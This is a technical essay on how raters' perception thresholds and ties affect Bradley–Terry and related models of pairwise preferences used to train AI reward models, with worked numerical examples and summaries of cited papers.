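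Horan proves that choice probabilities come from some threshold Luce rule exactly when they satisfy two axioms from Luce's monograph. The first, the Luce choice axiom, has two parts. One part covers sets in which every option has some chance against every other. It requires the probability of choosing x from such a set to equal the probability of choosing any member of a smaller set containing x, multiplied by the probability of choosing x when only the smaller set is available. The other part covers all other sets, and requires that removing an option that never wins against some member of the set leaves the remaining probabilities unchanged, as removing soda does in Alice's case. The second axiom, Luce transitivity, requires that if x beats y at least half the time, y beats z at least half the time, and at least one of those wins is certain, then x is certain to beat z.

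One of Horan's examples violates Luce transitivity. Three options have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, and the middle option eliminates the worst but the best does not. The best option beats the middle one 3/5 of the time, and the middle one always beats the worst, yet the best beats the worst only 3/4 of the time. Elimination still follows a semiorder, but its underlying ranking contradicts the utilities by putting the middle option above the best. Luce had conjectured that choices satisfying the choice axiom need this kind of transitivity to fit on a one-dimensional scale. Horan's theorem confirms the conjecture if the intervals and the utilities must agree on the order, but the conjecture is false if each utility only has to lie somewhere in its interval.

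Most preference labels compare only two responses, so they cannot test everything the choice axiom implies about larger sets. They can test one consequence, the product rule. If a rater picks x over y at odds of 2 to 1 and y over z at odds of 3 to 1, the rater must pick x over z at odds of 6 to 1, unless the rater never picks z over x.

### What random choices reveal about utility

Under the threshold Luce rule, the choice probabilities determine the semiorder, because x eliminates y exactly when y never wins against x. They also determine the ratio v(x)/v(y) for any pair in which both options sometimes win, since that ratio is the odds of choosing x over y. Multiplying the odds along a chain of such pairs gives the ratio for the options at its two ends.

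In the last section, error-free labels showed the order of P, Q and R but not whether Q was nearer to P or to R. Suppose the rater now follows a threshold Luce rule with the same utilities as rewards and the same threshold of 1. The rater then makes some mistakes on pairs within the threshold, and the odds on those pairs give the distances. Q beats P at odds of e^0.6, or about 1.82 to 1, and R beats Q at the same odds, so Q is exactly halfway between P and R. S beats R at about 1.65 to 1. The product of the three odds is about 5.47, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.7 between S and P, even though S wins every comparison with P.

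The chain never reaches T, which always wins, so any sufficiently high utility for T fits the data. Horan calls two options linked if a chain of pairs without a certain winner connects them. Within each linked group, the probabilities determine v up to a common factor. They do so for the whole set only if every pair is linked, and Echenique and Saito need a similar richness condition. If every pair is linked and the rater eliminates any option, such a chain must connect that option to one that always beats it. Indifference then cannot be transitive, as in the row of coffee cups.

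Real datasets make it hard to tell a response that never wins from one that seldom wins. If a pair gets four independent labels, a response with a 25% chance of winning each comparison has a 32% chance of losing all four. With ten labels, it still has a 6% chance of losing every one.

### Two models with a tie outcome

Horan's rule produces a winner every time. Statisticians who wanted to analyse recorded ties had already extended Bradley–Terry to three outcomes, and two of their models remain standard, one by Rao and Kupper from 1967 and one by Davidson from 1970. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives both sets of formulas. With d for the reward difference r(x) − r(y) and α for a threshold of zero or more, the Rao–Kupper model is

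P(x wins) = σ(d − α)
P(y wins) = σ(−d − α)
P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) σ(d − α) σ(−d − α)

In the model, a judge estimates the reward difference with a logistic error and calls a tie if the estimate is smaller than α in either direction. Chen and colleagues quote Rao and Kupper's reason for the threshold, that a judge's "sense of perception is not sharp enough" to detect a small difference. The probability of a win, plotted against the true reward difference, is the logistic curve moved α to the right. Setting α to zero removes ties and reduces the model to Bradley–Terry. As the error shrinks towards zero with α fixed, the labels become those of a semiorder.

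The rater applies the threshold to the perceived difference, which varies from one comparison to the next. Two equally good responses therefore do not always tie, and the rater can even prefer the worse one when they differ in quality. With Rao–Kupper noise, x wins more than half of its comparisons with y, counting ties in the total, exactly when d exceeds α. This condition defines a fixed relation, a semiorder that describes what usually happens, although individual labels can depart from it.

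Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom instead. For two options with strengths e^r(x) and e^r(y), the axiom requires the ratio of x's wins to y's wins to equal the ratio of their strengths. Davidson kept that ratio and added the assumption that the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. With ν for the parameter that controls how common ties are, the result is

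P(x wins) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)
P(y wins) = e^(−d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)
P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)

The derivation of this model uses no threshold. If ν is 1, x wins with probability σ(d/2)², and a tie has probability 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2). These are the probabilities for two independent Bradley–Terry votes on half the reward difference, where x wins if both votes favour it and a split counts as a tie.

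Chen and colleagues use both models in direct preference optimization and assume that equally good responses tie half the time. This gives α = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in the Rao–Kupper model and ν = 1 in Davidson's. The table uses these values.

| Reward difference | Rao–Kupper: tie | Rao–Kupper: better response wins | Davidson: tie | Davidson: better response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% (either one) | 50% | 25% (either one) |
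| 1 | 42% | 48% | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 11% | 87% | 30% | 67% |

By construction, the models predict the same tie rate when the difference is zero, but their predictions diverge as the difference grows. At a difference of 6, Rao–Kupper predicts a tie in less than 1% of comparisons and Davidson in 9%. Tie labels on lopsided pairs are therefore the best data for distinguishing the two models.

The two models also differ on the labels that do have a winner. At a difference of 1, the better response wins 73% of these under Davidson's model, as in Bradley–Terry, because the choice axiom fixes the ratio of wins. Under Rao–Kupper it wins 81%. Rao–Kupper judges call a tie on most of the comparisons they perceive as close to even, so the winners they do name are more reliable.

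### Many raters with different thresholds

Under forced choice, raters' thresholds can show up only in the win rates. A reward model usually learns from the pooled labels of many raters, each of whom sees a given pair at most once. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon point out that a choice probability has a different meaning in such data. Economists often use it for the share of a population that prefers one option, while psychologists use it for the chance that one person picks that option on a given occasion.

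The following calculation shows what pooled forced choices look like if every rater has a threshold. Assume that all raters share one latent utility u, since raters who rank the responses differently raise a separate problem. Let Δ be the amount by which the better response's utility exceeds the other's. A rater whose threshold is below Δ always picks the better response, and any other rater tosses a fair coin. Let G(Δ) be the share of raters whose threshold is below Δ. The better response then wins with probability

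G(Δ) + ½(1 − G(Δ)) = ½ + ½G(Δ)

An example in *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) has the same structure. Its agent tosses a coin with probability r and otherwise maximises utility, so it chooses the better option with probability 1 − r/2. Setting r = 1 − G(Δ) gives the formula above. Raters who always pick the first response they see when indifferent would produce the same pooled rates as raters who toss a coin, provided that the order on the screen is random, but raters who pick the longer response when indifferent would not.

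For pooled choices to follow Bradley–Terry exactly, with u as the reward, ½ + ½G(Δ) has to equal σ(Δ). Solving for G gives

G(Δ) = 2σ(Δ) − 1 = (1 − e^(−Δ)) / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = tanh(Δ/2)

This function starts at 0 when Δ is 0 and rises towards 1, so it is a valid cumulative distribution of thresholds. It is called the half-logistic distribution, and it describes the absolute value of a logistic error. Its median is ln 3, or about 1.10. A tenth of raters have thresholds below 0.20, and a tenth have thresholds above 2.94.

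| Utility difference Δ | Raters who can tell | Raters who toss a coin | Better response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 76% | 62% |
| 1 | 46% | 54% | 73% |
| 2 | 76% | 24% | 88% |
| 3 | 91% | 9% | 95% |

At a difference of 1, the pooled error rate is 27%. A developer who thinks in terms of noise would conclude that each rater has a 27% chance of making a mistake. But in the threshold population, 46% of raters never make a mistake on that pair, and the other 54% are wrong half the time.

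The cuts described earlier produce the same population. If each rater has a probability level c drawn uniformly between 50% and 100%, and follows the semiorder obtained by cutting a Bradley–Terry model at c, then the thresholds ln(c/(1 − c)) have exactly the half-logistic distribution. In this sense, a Bradley–Terry model is an equally weighted mixture of its own semiorders, which may belong to several people or, on Roberts's other reading, to one person at different times.

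*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) gathers derivations of the formula from starting points that include Luce's choice axiom and maximum entropy. Because so many assumptions lead to the same formula, there is reason for caution about inferring any of them from a good fit. The same caution applies beyond the logistic curve. For example, one rater might toss a coin whenever the utility difference Δ between two responses is smaller than δ, and otherwise pick the better one. Another might have no threshold but misjudge every difference by δ, upwards or downwards with equal probability, and pick whichever response then looks better. The second rater's error never changes the pick when Δ exceeds δ and reverses it half the time when Δ is smaller, so the two raters have the same win rates on every pair.

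Every population of thresholds therefore produces the same win rates as some symmetric noise model, and vice versa. Normal errors, for instance, correspond to thresholds distributed like the absolute value of a normal variable. A developer cannot tell which account is true from the win rates in pooled forced choices, however many labels they collect.

The equivalence holds only for each pair's win rate. Suppose the same raters judge a pair twice, with a utility difference of 1, and each rater's threshold stays the same. The 46% who can tell the two items apart give the same answer both times, and the rest do so half the time, so the two judgements agree 73% of the time. If instead every rater makes independent logistic errors, the two judgements agree only 61% of the time. Repeated labels could therefore distinguish stable thresholds from noise, but they could not distinguish noise from thresholds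 that change between judgements.

A tie button would also help. With a difference of 1, the threshold population would call a tie 54% of the time, pick the better response 46% of the time and never pick the worse one. Under both the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, at the settings in the earlier table, the worse response wins more than 10% of the time.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

Pooled forced choices can still reject both accounts together if they violate strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x beats z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. If the rates are 60% and 80%, x must beat z at least 80% of the time. Bradley–Terry always satisfies the condition because the reward difference between x and z is at least as large as either of the other two differences, and the logistic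 curve is increasing.

The same argument works for a population of threshold raters, provided that for any positive utility difference Δ, some raters have thresholds smaller than Δ, so that G(Δ) is above zero. Winning at least half the time then means having at least as high a utility. If x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, the difference between x and z is at least as large as the difference between x and y or between y and z. Since G never falls as the difference grows, x's win rate against z is at least as high as x's against y and y's against z.

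Without the proviso the condition can fail badly. Suppose every rater has a threshold of 1 and chooses by coin toss when the difference between two items is within it. P and Q each win half of their comparisons, as do Q and R, but P never beats R. This violates even weak stochastic transitivity, which would require only that P beat R at least half the time. The intransitivity of indifference has carried over to choice rates. A few raters with very fine discrimination would remove the violation, because Q would then beat P, and R would beat Q, slightly more than half the time.

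Ryan's main theorem states that, on a countable set of options, strong stochastic transitivity holds exactly when each option can be given a utility such that the option with the higher utility in any pair wins more than half the time, and raising an option's utility never lowers its win rate. The win rate doesn't have to depend on the difference between the two utilities, or be a logistic function of that difference as in Bradley–Terry. Passing a test of strong stochastic transitivity therefore supports a single scale of quality but gives no particular support to Bradley–Terry.

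People often violate strong stochastic transitivity. In a 1969 experiment by Tversky and Russo, described by He and Natenzon, prison inmates in Michigan had to pick the larger of two rectangles. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and each was chosen half the time against the other. A third, slightly larger rectangle was chosen 85% of the time against the one it resembled in shape, but only 67% of the time against the other. Strong stochastic transitivity requires both figures to be at least 85%.

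The failures in He and Natenzon's examples occur because some pairs are easier to compare than others. In Savage's example, a child cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a bell to the bicycle makes it clearly better than the same bicycle without one, but the child still cannot choose between it and the pony. In a laboratory study, 21 Caltech students chose one lottery 95% of the time over a second with a smaller prize and a lower chance of winning, but only 78% of the time over a third that they valued about the same as the second.

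He and Natenzon study a model that allows for this by dividing the utility difference by a distance d(x, y), which is larger for pairs that have less in common. They prove that, on a finite set, the model fits exactly the choice probabilities that satisfy moderate transitivity. This condition requires the rate at which x beats z to exceed the smaller of the other two rates, unless all three are equal. The rectangle example satisfies it, since 67% is above 50%.

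In the threshold population, the distance d(x, y) can be read as a factor that multiplies every rater's threshold for a pair, so that the better option wins with probability ½ + ½G(Δ/d(x, y)). For the rectangles, the observed rates would then mean that raters detected the extra area in 70% of judgements when the shapes were similar and 34% when they were not. A Bradley–Terry model has no such distance. It would give the two rectangles of equal area the same reward, and so predict the same win rate for the larger rectangle against both. The same restriction applies to a reward model when a rater can easily tell which of two edits of an email is better but struggles to compare either edit with an email written in a different style.

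## What a Bradley–Terry fit does to labels from a rater with a threshold

If a developer compares every pair of responses equally often and counts ties as half a win, a Bradley–Terry fit puts the responses in the right order but gets the probabilities wrong. If the developer labels only some of the pairs, or if the reward model is a network in which responses share features, the order can be wrong too.

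### Two ties and a win

The smallest case of intransitive indifference has three responses, with a ~ b, b ~ c and a ≻ c. Suppose the rater judges each pair the same number of times and always gives the same answer for a given pair, and the developer counts a tie as half a win for each side. Under forced choice, a rater who tosses a fair coin when indifferent produces the same average labels.

For a single comparison of x with y, let ℓ be 1 if x wins, ½ for a tie and 0 if x loses. The slope of the loss in r(x) is σ(r(x) − r(y)) − ℓ. At the minimum, these slopes add up to zero for every response, which gives the score equations:

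wins of x, with ties as half = sum of σ(r(x) − r(y)) over all comparisons of x with some y

In other words, the predicted number of wins equals the recorded number. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this identity to the mathematician Zermelo and to later rediscoveries by Bradley and Terry and by Ford.

Here a has 1.5 wins from two comparisons, b has 1 and c has 0.5. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, so we can set r(b) to zero. The equation for b then gives r(c) = −r(a), and with t for r(a), the equation for a becomes

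σ(t) + σ(2t) = 1.5

The solution is t ≈ 0.756, since 0.681 + 0.819 = 1.5. The model therefore predicts that a beats b 68% of the time and b beats c equally often, although the rater is indifferent between the items in each pair. It predicts that a beats c 82% of the time, although the rater always picks a. More labels of the same kind won't help, because no three numbers can make a equal to b, b equal to c and a greater than c.

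Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that picking the best of several responses gives the same result under any reward that ranks them correctly. But reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. According to Halpern and colleagues, the ideal result of such training multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is larger when the penalty is weaker, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If a, b and c start out equally likely and β is 3, the trained model produces a 90% of the time, b 9% and c 1%. The rater's answers don't support making a almost ten times as likely as b.

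If the developer drops the ties, only a ≻ c remains, so b is in no comparison and its reward can take any value. The loss on the remaining pair is log(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap r(a) − r(c). It falls from 0.049 at a gap of 3 to 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and keeps falling without reaching zero, so no finite gap minimizes it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the same weakness in direct preference optimization, which overfits when preferences are deterministic. A later method, identity preference optimization, replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that is smallest at a fixed margin, so the gap stops growing there.

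Stopping training early or penalizing large rewards also keeps the gap finite, but its size then depends on the developer's settings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards to guarantee that the loss has a minimum. For the single pair a and c, the gap is then 2.1 when λ is 0.1 and 3.9 when λ is 0.01. The penalty also sets r(b) to zero, halfway between a and c. This is the right place in the order only by coincidence, because the penalty gives a reward of zero to any response without a label, even the best one.

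### When the fit is finite

The five responses P, Q, R, S and T from the earlier example have no finite fit even with ties included, because T beats the other four. In general, a finite fit exists exactly when every way of splitting the responses into two groups gives each group at least one win or tie against the other. The fit is then unique up to an added constant.

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose that the lower group in some split has no win or tie against the upper group. Raising every reward in the upper group by the same amount leaves the differences within each group unchanged and lowers the loss on every comparison between the groups, so the loss has no minimum. If the groups are never compared, the loss doesn't change, and the distance between them is arbitrary.

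To see that the condition is sufficient, we sort the n responses by reward and call the difference between the highest and lowest rewards D. At least one pair of neighbours differs by D/(n − 1) or more. By assumption, some response below that gap has beaten or tied one above it, and that label alone adds more than half the gap to the loss. The loss therefore grows without limit as D grows, so the minimum lies at finite rewards. It is unique because the loss curves upwards in the reward difference of every compared pair, and the comparisons link all the responses.

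If an error-free rater with a constant threshold judges every pair, the labels meet this condition exactly when neighbours in utility always tie. A chain of ties then links all the responses, and the fit is finite. If the gap between two neighbours exceeds the threshold, every response above the gap beats every response below it, and the fit diverges. Once the developer drops the ties, a unique finite fit never exists, because the response with the highest utility has no losses.

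Without T, the other four responses have a finite fit, with rewards of 1.38 for S, 0.66 for R, −0.66 for Q and −1.38 for P. The rater is indifferent between R and Q, but the model predicts that R wins 79% of the time. The fitted gap between R and Q is 1.32, nearly twice the gap of 0.73 between S and R or between Q and P. The corresponding latent gaps are all 0.5 or 0.6. The fitted spacing comes from the win counts, which are 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.5. The alternative utilities given earlier, which put R and Q only 0.2 apart, produce the same labels and so the same fit.

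### Equal comparisons preserve the order

Suppose the developer compares every pair equally often. Let W(x) be the number of wins for x in one round of comparisons, with ties as half. If we add a comparison of x with itself, which counts as a tie, the score equation becomes

W(x) + ½ = f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(y)) over all responses y

The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t. So r(x) > r(y) exactly when W(x) > W(y), and equal win counts give equal rewards. Ranking options by their average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the result for pairs drawn uniformly at random. Halpern and colleagues use the argument above for a wider case, in which the developer draws both responses independently from one distribution.

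The threshold affects the fit only through the win counts. Counting each tie as half a win puts the responses in the same order as subtracting losses from wins, which gives the hidden ranking. The fitted rewards therefore match that ranking exactly and never reverse the order of the latent utilities. Although the Bradley–Terry model has no threshold, it recovers all the information about order in a complete set of labels.

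The argument uses only one property of the rater, that a response with higher utility does at least as well against every opponent. Populations with mixed thresholds and Rao–Kupper judges also have this property, if ties count as half a win. The argument also applies when developers sample both responses to a prompt from one language model, as is common, provided there are enough labels for chance to average out. It doesn't apply when they pair responses from different models or select pairs in some other way.

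The property can fail when some pairs are harder to judge than others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which every pair is compared equally often, but raters pay more attention to some pairs. Three items A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. At one setting, A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to notice. The better item wins the majority in every pair, but if each pair is compared once, A averages 1.20 wins and B 1.28, so the fit ranks B first. A constant threshold rules this out, because a rater who can tell B from C can also tell A from C.

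Comparing every pair equally often preserves the order of the responses but not the sizes of the gaps between their scores. Halpern and colleagues discuss near-duplicates, which are common because language models often phrase the same answer in several ways. Suppose the developer adds a copy of b to the three-response example, and the rater calls it equal to a, b and c. The equation for a becomes 2σ(t) + σ(2t) = 2, and t falls from 0.756 to 0.528. The predicted rate at which a beats c drops from 82% to 74%, although the rater's opinion of a and c has not changed. As more copies are added, the predicted rate approaches 50%.

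### Uneven comparisons can reverse it

The next example has six responses, a threshold of 1 and an error-free rater. The developer labels seven of the fifteen possible pairs, each equally often. x has slightly higher utility than y.

| Response | Utility | Labels | Wins | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1.6 | beats x; ties with m | 1.5 | 1.486 |
| m | 0.8 | ties with z and y | 1 | 1.002 |
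| x | 0.05 | loses to z; ties with y and n | 1 | −0.517 |
| y | −0.05 | beats w; ties with m and x | 2 | 0.517 |
| n | −0.8 | ties with x and w | 1 | −1.002 |
| w | −1.6 | loses to y; ties with n | 0.5 | −1.486 |

The fit predicts that y beats x 74% of the time. The score equations confirm the rewards:

z: 0.619 against m + 0.881 against x = 1.5
m: 0.381 against z + 0.619 against y = 1
y: 0.381 against m + 0.738 against x + 0.881 against w = 2

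Turning the example upside down swaps z with w, m with n, and y with x, so the other three equations also hold. A chain of ties links all six responses, so this is the only fit.

The reversal happens because the training loss on a tie is smallest when the two rewards are equal. So y's tie with m pulls y up, and x's tie with n pulls x down. The direct tie between x and y pulls them together, but too weakly to prevent the reversal. Beating w raises y further and losing to z lowers x, although x would also have beaten w and y would also have lost to z. If the developer labelled all fifteen pairs, x and y would each beat w, lose to z and tie with everything else, and their rewards would be equal.

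The seven labels are consistent with either order of x and y, so the fit to them is overconfident but does not contradict the evidence. It does contradict the evidence if the developer adds a seventh response, p, with a utility of −1. The rater prefers x to p, since they differ by 1.05, but calls y and p a tie, since they differ by 0.95. These two labels imply that u(x) > u(p) + 1 ≥ u(y), so x must be better than y. But when the developer adds both comparisons at the same frequency as the others, the fit still puts y above x, by 0.24, and predicts that y beats x 56% of the time. It puts every other pair in the right order.

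Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the mismatch between actual and predicted choice rates, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The choice of pairs affects the fit because each pair is weighted by how often the developer compares it. Pairs without labels have no weight, so nothing in the loss corrects the model's predictions for them.

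They also tested what happens when no Bradley–Terry model fits the data. They took choice rates that follow the model and altered them in a way that left the best-fitting rewards unchanged. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards were close to the best-fitting ones in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice rates was 2.8 percentage points with the original rates and 6.6 points with the altered ones. More data improved the estimate of the best-fitting rewards, but even those rewards couldn't reproduce the altered choice rates.

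### Raters who misjudge differences

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, consider a noisier rater, who follows the Rao–Kupper model with θ = e^α as the threshold parameter. They assume forced choice and suppose that each response in a tied pair is equally likely to win. The observed rate for x is then its win probability plus half the tie probability. If d is the true reward difference, the Bradley–Terry difference that matches this rate is

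d + log[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d)) ]

The second term is the bias. It has the opposite sign to d, so the fit understates how much better the better response is. Its size never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.51 when θ is 3 and 0.96 when θ is 5. When θ is 3, the fit shrinks very small differences by a quarter and large ones by about half a unit.

The formula gives each pair its own target reward difference, but each response has only one reward, so the differences have to add up. With θ at 3, a true difference of 1 has a target of 0.768 and a true difference of 2 has a target of 1.614. If three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, meeting the two smaller targets puts the outer responses 1.536 apart, not 1.614, so no set of rewards can meet all three. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted gaps are 0.79 for the adjacent pairs and 1.58 for the outer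 pair, and the predictions are off by about half a percentage point.

If the rater can call ties and the developer drops them, the bias reverses and the fit overstates differences, because the winners that Rao–Kupper judges name are more reliable. With θ at 3, true differences of 1 and 2 appear as 1.47 and 2.80. These targets aren't additive either, since twice 1.47 is 2.94, not 2.80.

Mismatches of this kind can show up in real votes. Xing proves that Bradley–Terry rewards can match a set of choice rates exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Xing tested this condition on votes from Arena, dropping ties (31% of the total) and keeping 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. A single score per model could not represent 4.2% of the data, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone. Noise would produce a share that large less than 1% of the time.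 Xing attributes the misfit to attention that varies between pairs, but noisy raters with a constant threshold would also cause some misfit once ties are dropped. Either way, the misfit is small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison.

Liu and colleagues also ran a fine-tuning test. They asked two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, to identify pairs of equally good responses in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with more than 160,000 comparisons. Llama labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen 3,553. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model by direct preference optimization, once with the ordinary loss and once with a loss that includes a tie probability, and varied the share of tied pairs in the training data. One language model labelled the ties and the other judged the results.

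The win rate of the version with ties rose with the share of tied pairs and was well above 50% when all the pairs were ties. But in that case the ordinary method learned only from pairs that the labelling model considered equal, so it was a weak competitor. Ties made up between 0.5% and 2.2% of pairs in the full dataset, and the two labelling models differed fourfold in how many they found. Liu and colleagues name the lack of human tie labels as their main limitation, and the test does not show whether the bias matters for human raters.

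### Labelling only near pairs

If every labelled pair lies within the threshold, every label is a tie, and equal rewards satisfy all the score equations. They are the only solution when the comparisons link all the responses. If the coffee drinker judges only the 400 pairs of neighbouring cups, all 401 cups get the same fitted reward, and the model predicts that the drinker is equally likely to choose one cube of sugar or five. Forcing the drinker to choose within each pair would only add random differences between neighbouring cups' rewards, which would shrink towards zero as labels accumulate.

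A developer who trusts the Bradley–Terry model could easily collect such data. In that model, a label carries the most information about a reward difference when the two responses are about equally good, so a method that selects the most uncertain pairs will favour close ones. Sun and colleagues also recommend pairs that are fairly close in reward, because estimates of a difference become unstable when one response almost always wins. But they assume that raters make more mistakes on close pairs. In their example with normally distributed rewards, raters label 67% of pairs correctly when the variance of the rewards is 1 and 84% when it is 10.

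Xing explains that an even split can be uninformative because it may mean either that two responses are equally good or that the rater could not detect the difference. If the better response has log odds of 0.1, so that it wins 52.5% of the time, Xing's lower bound implies that any method needs at least 324 labels to identify it with at most a 5% chance of error. For every pair inside a fixed threshold, the log odds are zero, and no number of labels is enough.

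Pairs that differ by much more than the threshold don't help much with fine distinctions either, because the better response always wins. The useful comparisons are with a third response about one threshold away, like the comparisons with cup 151 that revealed the order of cups 100 and 101.

Comparing only responses of similar utility can also hide a steady decline. Suppose a developer updates a language model ten times and asks a rater with a threshold of 1 to compare each version's responses only with those of the version before. If every update lowers the utility by 0.9, the rater calls all ten comparisons ties, though the total loss is 9. A reward model fitted to those labels would score all eleven versions equally, so optimising against it would not prevent the decline. If the rater compared each version with the original instead, they would notice the decline at the second update, when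 the loss reaches 1.8.

### Shared features

The results so far give each response its own reward, independent of the others. Real reward models can't work this way. Sun and colleagues note that a preference dataset typically has about half as many comparisons as responses, with each response compared once. If the rewards were separate, the fit would put an infinite gap between the two responses in any pair with a winner, and nothing would connect the rewards in one pair to those in another. A network computes all the rewards from shared features, so a label on one pair affects the scores of responses that raters never compared.

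This can supply information that the labels lack. Suppose the reward for a cup of coffee is a single weight multiplied by its sugar content. Training only on the comparison between the first cup and the last makes the weight negative, which ranks all 401 cups correctly, including neighbours that the drinker cannot tell apart. Dropping the ties does not harm the order here, but the weight still grows without limit unless a penalty is added.

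The guarantee that equal comparisons provide can also fail when features are shared. Suppose each response has two features, and the rater's utility is 0.9 times the first plus 0.2 times the second. The threshold is 1, and the developer compares all six pairs equally often, counting ties as half. The reward model uses the same two features and only has to learn their weights, so it could represent the rater's utility exactly.

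| Response | Features | Utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (0, −1) | −0.20 | −0.55 |
| d | (0.1, −0.3) | 0.03 | −0.12 |

The rater prefers a to c, whose utilities differ by 1.1, and calls the other five pairs ties. The fitted weights are 0.49 and 0.55, so the model treats the two features as about equally important and ranks b above d, although d has the higher utility. If the model instead fitted a separate reward for each response, b and d would get equal rewards because their records are identical. The error is small here, since the model predicts that b beats d 53% of the time, but it could be larger when the same weights score new responses that differ much more in the second feature.

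Theorists have found worse failures when several people or principles contribute labels. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that a reward that is linear in fixed features can rank a pair against a unanimous preference, which the unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit never does when all pairs are compared equally often. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends this to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Both are worst-case results that place responses to cause the failure, so they do not show how often it happens in practice.

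Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure as comparisons competing for weights of limited size. When voters disagree about a pair, their opposing labels penalise a large reward difference in either direction, which limits how large the weights can become. Minimising the loss then favours the comparisons that are most common or have the largest feature differences, and the fit may get a small but unanimous one wrong. A tie counted as half a win for each option has the same form as two opposing votes, so a single rater with a threshold can create the same limit. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that the failure can occur with a single voter who has no threshold if the developer caps the size of the weights. Two comparisons with large feature differences then determine the direction of the reward, and the fit reverses a third, much closer pair.

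Choosing the comparisons differently can prevent some of these failures. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, for linear rewards and under further assumptions, the fit agrees with unanimous preferences when the feature differences between compared responses have equal length and point uniformly in all directions. Even then, the fit can contradict a consistent ranking that a majority supports in every pair. Real responses are not spaced so evenly, and a rater with a threshold would call every pair a tie if the common length were too short.

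Pukdee and colleagues measured a related quantity on real data. They trained a linear reward model on each of four datasets, using fixed features from Llama 3.1 8B and 10,000 pairs per dataset, and tested all four models on pairs from UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets. For each training set, they calculated the typical reward gap and the connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test.

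| Training data | Reward gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the best coverage of the four datasets and gave better accuracy than the two safety-focused ones, despite its smaller reward gaps. UltraFeedback did best, helped by training and test pairs from the same source. In separate experiments with artificial data, better connectivity did not help when the reward gaps were too small. The comparison covers only four datasets, and its test labels came from another reward model and never include ties. The accuracy figures therefore count each prediction on a near-equal pair as right or wrong, even where a human rater would have called a tie.

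## Reward models that include a threshold

For the labels a ~ b, b ~ c and a ≻ c, the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts that a beats b 68% of the time and beats c 82% of the time. A Rao–Kupper model, which adds a tie outcome and a threshold α, can match the labels almost perfectly. If a's reward is 10 higher than b's, b's is 10 higher than c's, and α is 15, then a and b tie with probability 1 − σ(10 − 15) − σ(−10 − 15), or about 0.993, and so do b and c. The rewards of a and c differ by 20, so a beats c with probability σ(20 − 15), which is also about 0.993. The reward model still gives each response a single number, and the only added parameter is α.

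### What the extra parameter does

To train such a model, a developer minimises −log σ(d − α) for each pair with a winner, where d is the winner's lead in reward. For a tie the loss is

−log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) − log(e^(2α) − 1)

The first two terms are the losses for a win by each side, with α subtracted from both leads. The third depends only on α. When α is close to zero, a tie therefore pulls the rewards together just as one ordinary Bradley–Terry win for each response would. A large α removes most of that pull while the reward gap is inside the threshold. At a gap of 10, the slope of the tie loss is almost 1 when α is near zero and 0.007 when α is 15.

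If a Rao–Kupper model gives every label a probability above one half, every winner's reward exceeds the loser's by more than α, and the rewards of every tied pair differ by less than α. The rewards therefore represent the labels as a semiorder. This rules out the reversal in the last section, where a Bradley–Terry fit ranked y above x although the labels implied the opposite order.

The benefit depends on letting α grow. The logistic error in the model has a fixed size, so α also sets how large the threshold is compared with the noise. With α fixed at ln 3, or about 1.10, the best fit to the three labels puts neighbours 0.90 apart. In that fit, a is slightly more likely to beat b (45%) than to tie with it (43%), and a beats c 67% of the time.

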